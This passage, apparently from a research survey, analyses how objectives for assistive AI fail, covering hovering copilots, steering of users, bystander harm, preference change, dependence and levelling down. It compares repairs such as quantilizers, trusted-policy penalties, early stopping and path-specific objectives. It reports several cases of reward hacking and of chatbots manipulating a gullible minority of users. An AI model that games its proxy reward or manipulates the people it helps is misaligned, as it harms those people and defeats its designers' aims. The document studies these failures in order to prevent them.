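*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) gives some evidence that a copilot can help without taking over. Eight people played blocks of 30 games of Lunar Lander, where it can be hard to separate help from overriding because the thrust that steadies the craft also keeps it off the ground. Alone, the players landed at the goal 14% of the time and crashed 85.8% of the time. An ordinary copilot cut crashes to 3.6% but reduced the players' autonomy. A copilot that intervened selectively also cut crashes significantly, and players rated it higher than the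 ordinary one for ease of use, control and autonomy. Eight players are too few to tell how well this would work for people in general.

Levelling down remains. A planner that divides money between people needs power over their payoffs to do its job at all, and that power is enough for it to level down. Even a planner that can give but never take away can do so. Suppose it could give the richer of two people 10 more, and nobody else has a use for that 10. If the planner's penalty weight λ is 1.5, the gift changes its score by

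(1 − 1.5) × 10 = −5

So the planner leaves the 10 unused because of the shape of the formula. Limiting the planner's influence on people's minds or choices wouldn't change that.

Bystander harm also remains, because the test limits only what the assistant can do to its user. The diagrams show that the grid experiments involved two different mechanisms. When an assistant freezes a bystander to keep the user's route clear, arrows run from its action through the bystander's movement to the user's progress and then to the reward, so the assistant has a control incentive over the bystander rather than the user. When it pushes a box out of the user's way and the box traps the bystander, the trapping need not lead to any reward. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the bystander's loss is an externality, meaning harm to someone the objective doesn't cover. Taking away the assistant's power over the bystander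 would prevent both harms, but the single-root hypothesis concerns power over the person being helped.

Dependence can also remain when an AI has no incentive to control the person it helps. Suppose a homework chatbot's reward counts correct answers, and the chatbot supplies every answer itself. The student's skill declines for lack of practice, but that skill doesn't affect the answers. The causal diagram therefore has no arrow from skill to reward, and the chatbot has no control incentive over the skill. Removing the chatbot's other ways of affecting the student wouldn't prevent the decline, because the answers cause it, and they are the intended help.

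A chatbot rewarded for repeat visits does have an incentive to keep students less skilled, because less skilled students come back more often. In any one session, it might behave the same as a chatbot without that reward, giving full answers to every question. To tell the two mechanisms apart, researchers could train copies of one chatbot with and without a reward for later visits, then check whether the copies with that reward teach less.

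### The case for one root

All seven failures require power over somebody's situation. The copilot has to reach the controls, the assistant has to be able to push boxes, and the planner has to handle the money. Without these powers, a system could have the same reward and harm nobody. Carroll and colleagues point out in their paper on manipulation that incentives also depend on power. A system that can't change people has nothing to gain by trying, while one that can do it easily will often gain, because its reward usually depends on what people do. If so, several of these failures could get worse together as systems become more capable, even though their formulas have little in common.

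Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) defend the most ambitious unified account in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They argue that systems built to do what people intend will tend to reduce human agency, meaning people's power to control their present and future goals, and that this happens by design. They say standard approaches treat human intentions as if nothing else affected them. But people form their intentions partly in response to the systems they use, so a system can satisfy those intentions by changing them. Mitelut and colleagues argue that reducing agency eventually becomes the simplest way to satisfy them.

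Their account doesn't require a system that seeks power or lies. In their simulations, truthful systems recommend actions to simulated people without coercing them, yet chance biases can grow until people have fewer real options. When the systems can also affect people's values, they can change those values drastically, even if their influence is ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on a person. The simulations show that such a feedback loop can amplify small effects, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens to real people, whose friends and habits may counteract it.

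Loss of agency describes much of what goes wrong in the seven cases. The pilot can't land, the bystander can't leave the hallway, and the student can't solve problems alone. But the same result can have different causes. The pilot loses control because the reward gives no value to having landed, while the student loses skill because nobody included it in the reward. Loss of agency doesn't describe levelling down well, because when a classifier misses a patient's cancer to equalize detection rates between two groups, the main loss is to the patient's health.

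### Why power explains little by itself

The main objection to power as the common root is that all help requires it. A surgeon has more power over a patient than most recommender systems have over their users, and a good teacher changes what students want as well as what they know. If every helper has power over someone's situation, whether it succeeds or fails, we can't predict which it will do just from knowing that it has power.

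*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that such influence is a problem in itself. It describes preferences as continuous processes with several layers, which interaction with AI and everything else keeps reshaping. On this view, no helper can leave preferences alone, so designers can only try to choose between kinds of influence.

This objection makes a convincing case that power doesn't explain why these objectives fail. Power is still a warning sign, though, because it increases the harm a flawed objective can do. For example, if two copilots have the same flawed reward, one that can lock the pilot out can do much more harm than one that can't.

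Other work provides evidence against a single root, though it doesn't discuss these seven cases together. *Embedded Agency* follows Manheim and Garrabrant in listing at least four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* showed that a proxy can also fail without control over anyone if very large errors are common enough. For example, a charity that uses a questionnaire to find the ten neediest of a million applicants could choose the ten whose forms contain the largest errors, without influencing any applicant.

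Manipulation fits the hypothesis better than most of the other failures, but Carroll and colleagues deny that even manipulation requires an incentive. A language model can learn manipulative phrases by imitating human-written text, whether or not these phrases raise any reward. An incentive isn't sufficient either, since a system may have too little data or training to act on it. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

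*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points to a broader possible root, the overemphasis on metrics. This explanation covers most of the cases, but it has the same weakness as power, because metrics also contribute to the successes. The empowerment bonus, for example, helped when its weight was small.

The hypothesis holds up better if it is limited to steering and preference change. In those cases, the system can alter the standard that determines its score, because that standard is whatever the person currently wants or approves of. In hovering, levelling down and dependence through neglect, the standard stays the same but was wrong or incomplete from the start. Recording the person's goal in advance should therefore help with the first group but not the second. If a cook writes down a dish before dinner and the helper's score depends on that dish, persuading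 the cook to want a different one no longer raises the score. If a pilot writes down a landing pad before takeoff, a copilot rewarded for the pilot's empowerment will still hover.

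## Repairs that apply to every objective

Many repairs work for only one proxy. Joint empowerment, for example, can protect a bystander but doesn't prevent flattery. Researchers have also proposed three more general repairs: making a system optimize its proxy less strongly, not rewarding it for changing the person it helps, and combining two proxies that have different weaknesses.

Each of these would prevent some of the seven failures, but none would prevent them all. The best evidence is for keeping a system close to behavior that people already trust, which worked in several detailed simulations and with a language model. The likely effects are:

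| Failure | Optimize less | Don't reward influence | Combine empowerment and goal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | Prevents it if trusted pilots land | No effect | Prevents it once the goal is clear |
| Steering | Limits it | Removes the incentive | Can bring it back |
| Bystander harm | Limits it if trusted behavior is considerate | Prevents freezing but not trapping | No effect |
| Preference change | Limits it | Removes the incentive but not all of the change | No effect |
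| Harmful influence | Limits it | Leaves nothing to reward | Doesn't apply |
| Dependence | Little effect | Helps only if the system gains from it | No effect |
| Levelling down | Can prevent it | No effect | Doesn't apply |

### Choosing at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with the example of a program whose only task is to make money on the stock market, and which has no reason to avoid causing a crash. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those skilled people take, ranks those actions by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q rather than searching for the best possible action.

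If D(a) is the probability of an action under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's probability of taking it is at most

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

With q at 0.1, a quantilizer makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was among skilled people. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that if the trusted actions lose an average of k through things the proxy leaves out, the quantilizer loses at most k/q on average.

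Suppose a copilot has 1,000 flight plans that human instructors use equally often. One plan is to hover forever. It has the highest proxy score, but it does the pilot 100 points of harm that the proxy doesn't measure, so k is 0.1. The other plans do no hidden harm.

| q | Plans to choose from | Average proxy score | Average hidden loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
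| 0.1 | Best 100 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.01 | Best 10 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| 0.001 | Hovering only | 10 | 100 | −90 |

The pilot does best with q at 0.1. The designers can't see the last two columns, though, so they have to guess how small q can safely be.

The k/q bound assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only be a loss. Human tutoring breaks this assumption. Suppose 90% of tutors' lessons raise the student's skill by 1 point, while the other 10% lower it by 9 points because the tutor gives away the answers. The average change is 0, so the tutors look safe to copy. But if giving away answers produces the best practice scores, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 will choose only those lessons, and the student will lose 9 points every time. Carey extends the guarantee to cases where the hidden gains are limited, but the extended guarantee is much weaker. If the hidden gains and losses are both unlimited,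 there is no guarantee.

The bound also weakens when a helper makes many choices. With q at 0.1, three choices in a row can make a harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely as it was among skilled people. Carey avoids this by treating a complete policy as one choice.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using recordings of people playing them. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward, but its proxy was how far it leaned forward. An agent that maximized the proxy leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games, but copying all the human play without ranking it did somewhat better than quantilizing in two of them. Quantilizing clearly beat copying only for the hopping robot, with q at 0.01, even though Carey's guarantee applied only to video pinball.

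To use a quantilizer, designers also need a distribution of actions they can trust. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, and asks where such a distribution would come from. For a copilot, recordings of good pilots would probably be good enough. It is harder to say whose behavior a system should copy when it decides what a hundred million people see.

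### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers can subtract a penalty for departing from trusted actions instead of choosing among those actions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out how large the penalty should be, starting with the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward in the situations a trusted policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that produces less true reward than the trusted policy did.

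In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic. Average speed is a sensible proxy, since higher speeds usually go with shorter trips. But cars trained to maximize it block the on-ramps, so highway traffic speeds up while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation observed in human driving doesn't hold for these cars.

Laidlaw and colleagues' repair is to maximize

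J(proxy) − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

J(proxy) is the average proxy reward, and σ is how widely that reward varies under the trusted policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the trusted one. A proxy that correlates better with the true reward needs a smaller penalty. The penalty weight λ is 0.8σ at a correlation of 0.6 and 0.31σ at 0.95. If the gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty, the true reward has provably risen too, as long as the new policy does only things the trusted policy might also do.

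These are the true rewards, where higher is better:

| Simulation | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

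The penalty prevented reward hacking in all five tests. It captured about 86% of the possible improvement for insulin but only 11% for the pandemic. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the penalty weight that produced the most true reward, and a designer who could measure true reward wouldn't need a proxy. In the chatbot test, the "true" reward was only a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on that model because they found that a chatbot could exploit it too.

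The insulin results show why the penalty should cover situations as well as actions. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than the trusted one each time, the individual doses are almost the same, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Penalizing only the difference in doses produced no improvement over the trusted policy. Similarly, a tutor that gives away slightly more of each answer could leave a student far behind by the end of the year. The penalty would reflect this only if the system's record of the situation included what the student can do alone.

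When developers train chatbots on human feedback, they already penalize differences from a trusted chatbot, but they usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as the influence reward does. This grows much more slowly than χ² when a chatbot does things the trusted one rarely does. Suppose a chatbot gives 2% of its users an answer that the trusted chatbot would give them one time in a thousand, and treats everyone else normally. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.02 × ln 1,000, or about 0.14, while χ² is 0.02 × 999, or about 20. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found chatbots that manipulated a small gullible minority in this way. χ² might protect better against this, but the chatbot test in *Correlated Proxies* didn't involve gullible users.

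Staying close to a trusted policy should stop a copilot from hovering, since trusted pilots land. It can also protect bystanders who aren't in the reward, as it did for the drivers on the ramps. But it preserves the trusted policy's faults, so a homework chatbot that stays close to an ordinary chatbot will still give students the answers.

Work on this approach continues. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

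### Stopping before the proxy turns harmful

If a proxy helps at first and harms later, designers could stop training in between. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a rule for when to stop. They treat the proxy and the true reward as two directions and measure the angle θ between them. The angle is 0° if both always rank policies in the same order. Training should stop when

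gain in proxy per unit of change in behavior < sin θ × fastest possible gain

Early in training, the system can move almost straight in the proxy's direction, which also takes it toward the true goal if θ is below 90°. Later it runs into limits on what it can do and has to change direction. The proxy then rises more slowly, and the new direction may lead away from the true goal.

Levelling down shows how this works. Suppose a planner puts a penalty weight of 1.5 on the gap between two people's payoffs, but the true goal is their total payoff. Each unit given to the poorer person raises the planner's score by 2.5, and each unit of the richer person's payoff that it destroys raises the score by 0.5. The fastest possible gain is about 2.5 and the angle between the score and the true goal is about 56°, so the planner should stop when its gain falls below about 2.1. At first it helps the poorer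 person and destroys a little of the richer person's payoff. Once it can't help the poorer person any further, it can raise its score only by destroying more of the richer person's payoff. That gains only 0.5 a unit, which is below the threshold, so it stops. However, designers who knew the angle could have chosen a smaller penalty instead.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grids and other small artificial worlds with randomly generated rewards. True reward eventually fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule and in none with it, but the system lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward when the rule was used, depending on the type and size of the world. They suggest using it when avoiding a Goodhart failure is essential. The rule can stop training too late to help if the designers overestimate how close the proxy is to the true reward.

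### Softly maximizing

Heitzig and Potham build a limit on optimization into their agent from the start. It takes each action with a probability proportional to

2^(βQ)

Q is the long-term human power that the agent expects from the action, in bits, and β here is how strongly the agent favors actions with higher Q. The paper avoids having the agent always choose the highest-scoring action because the measure will almost certainly miss some subtle but important aspects of power, which full maximization might drive to undesirable levels. A low β is also risky because the agent will more often take actions that the measure correctly rates as disempowering.

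Suppose an agent has 99 ordinary options and one harmful option that scores 3 bits higher because of a flaw in the measure. With β at 1, the agent picks the harmful option about 7% of the time, and with β at 3, about 84%. If the flaw added 20 bits, the agent would pick it almost every time even with β at 1. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 that starts with equal chances for all 100 options would pick it at most 10% of the time, however large the flaw. Soft maximization therefore protects people from small errors in the measure better than from huge ones. Heitzig and Potham haven't tested how high β can safely go.

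### What optimizing less gives up

According to *Embedded Agency*, the four variants of Goodhart's law tend to appear in roughly this order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. If so, a modest limit on optimization should prevent steering, which is adversarial, more easily than dependence, which is causal.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) questions whether a general limit is worthwhile, because it makes the system worse at everything, including the planning people want from it. The paper describes shortening the planning horizon as more promising, since this leaves performance on short tasks intact. It reports that short-sighted training combined with approval feedback can keep language-model agents from reward hacking over several steps, including in a programming task where the agent writes tests before the code. This training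 would discourage a system from gradually changing someone's tastes, but not from flattering them in a single answer.

### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar and colleagues leave the system free to optimize as hard as it can but don't reward it for certain effects. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage through deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their path-specific objective gives an action credit for all its effects on the reward except those that pass through the delicate part:

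score(a) = expected U(a, Z_default)

U is the usual reward, and Z_default is the state the delicate part would have been in if the system had taken some default action.

In the simplest test of path-specific objectives, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to collect the 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way.

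If the person falls in by accident, the second agent does take the shorter route. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, since the agent can respond to changes it had no reason to cause. One might prefer the agent to pull the person out first, but it isn't rewarded for that.

They also tried the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, treating users' preferences as delicate. Preferences still drifted, but less than with ordinary training, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences a little. Accurate recommendations changed them more, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics. Krueger and colleagues' method of moving programs between groups of users slowed the drift at first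 but eventually increased it, since it also made the recommendations more accurate.

Unintended influence can continue after the incentive for it is gone, because the actions that earn the reward honestly may also change people, as with the flashy swords in Armstrong and Gorman's example.

The method is also hard to use outside a simulation. Designers have to decide what is delicate, observe it, and estimate how it would have developed under the default action. Experiments alone generally can't provide that estimate over more than one step, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system. A company could freeze its model of a user's tastes at the start, as one version of the method does, but that works only if those tastes would have changed little without the system.

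This repair best fits two of the seven failures, steering and preference change. It would also stop an assistant from freezing a bystander to clear the user's route, but not from accidentally trapping one behind a box.

For other failures, the delicate part would be what the system is supposed to change. A planner has to change people's payoffs, and a copilot has to change where the craft is. If designers treated a student's skill as delicate, a tutor would have no incentive to keep the student dependent, but it would also get no credit for teaching. An agent with only the influence reward would have no reward left.

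### Combining empowerment and goal inference

A helper rewarded for empowerment may never let a person commit to anything, while a helper that infers goals may commit to the wrong one too early. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid that would switch from goal inference to empowerment when the helper gets stuck. More generally, they want to work out how to combine help that depends on a person's goal with help that doesn't.

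Heitzig and Potham describe a gradual version. Their measure of power normally counts every possible goal equally. They suggest weighting each goal g by the helper's current belief that the person wants it:

I(s) = log₂ Σ P(g) × C(s)^ζ

As before, C is how reliably and quickly the person can reach the goal, and ζ is usually 2. The helper starts out protecting all the person's options and acts more like an assistant as it learns what they want. Designers can set how fast its beliefs change.

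Weighting goals by the copilot's beliefs about them can cure hovering. Suppose a pilot is above two pads and the discount factor is 0.99. Landing on the left pad now gives a C of 1 for the left pad and 0 for the right. Staying up one more step gives 0.99 for each. If both pads count equally, the sum is 1 for landing and 2 × 0.99² = 1.96 for staying up, so the copilot stays up. With beliefs as weights, landing is worth P(left), the probability that the pilot wants the left pad, and staying up is worth 0.99² = 0.98. The copilot therefore lands once P(left) is above 98%. With the numbers from the hallway example, where three steps toward the kitchen gave 95%, that would take four moves toward the left pad.

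The same weighting reduces the opposite error. While the helper is unsure of the goal, blocking any likely cell lowers its score, so it has a reason to keep them all open. But if the person's real goal isn't on the helper's list, that goal has a weight of 0, and the helper can block it without lowering its score. Keeping a little weight on every goal would prevent this, though the copilot would then need stronger evidence before landing.

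In theory, the two failures can therefore cancel out, but Du and colleagues didn't test their hybrid, and Heitzig and Potham offer theirs as an idea to explore.

A strong optimizer could still exploit whatever both proxies leave out. When the helper serves a single user, neither proxy gives any weight to bystanders, so the helper would still push the box into the hallway. Neither proxy counts what the user could do without the helper, unless the helper plans for its own absence. Adding a second proxy leaves fewer omissions, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also applies to a combined reward, and under its conditions one remaining omission is enough to cause harm.

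The combination can also reintroduce steering, which counting all goals equally had avoided. Suppose a person might want an easy goal, with a C of 1, or a hard one, with a C of 0.5. If the helper considers them equally likely, the person's power is log₂(0.5 + 0.125), or −0.68 bits. If the helper persuades the person to want the easy goal, and becomes 90% confident that they do, their power becomes log₂(0.9 + 0.025), or −0.11 bits. The helper gains 0.57 bits although neither goal has become easier to reach.

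Designers could remove this gain by having the helper judge all its plans using its current beliefs about the person's goal. The helper would then have no reason to change the person's mind, but it would also plan as if the person could never change their own mind.
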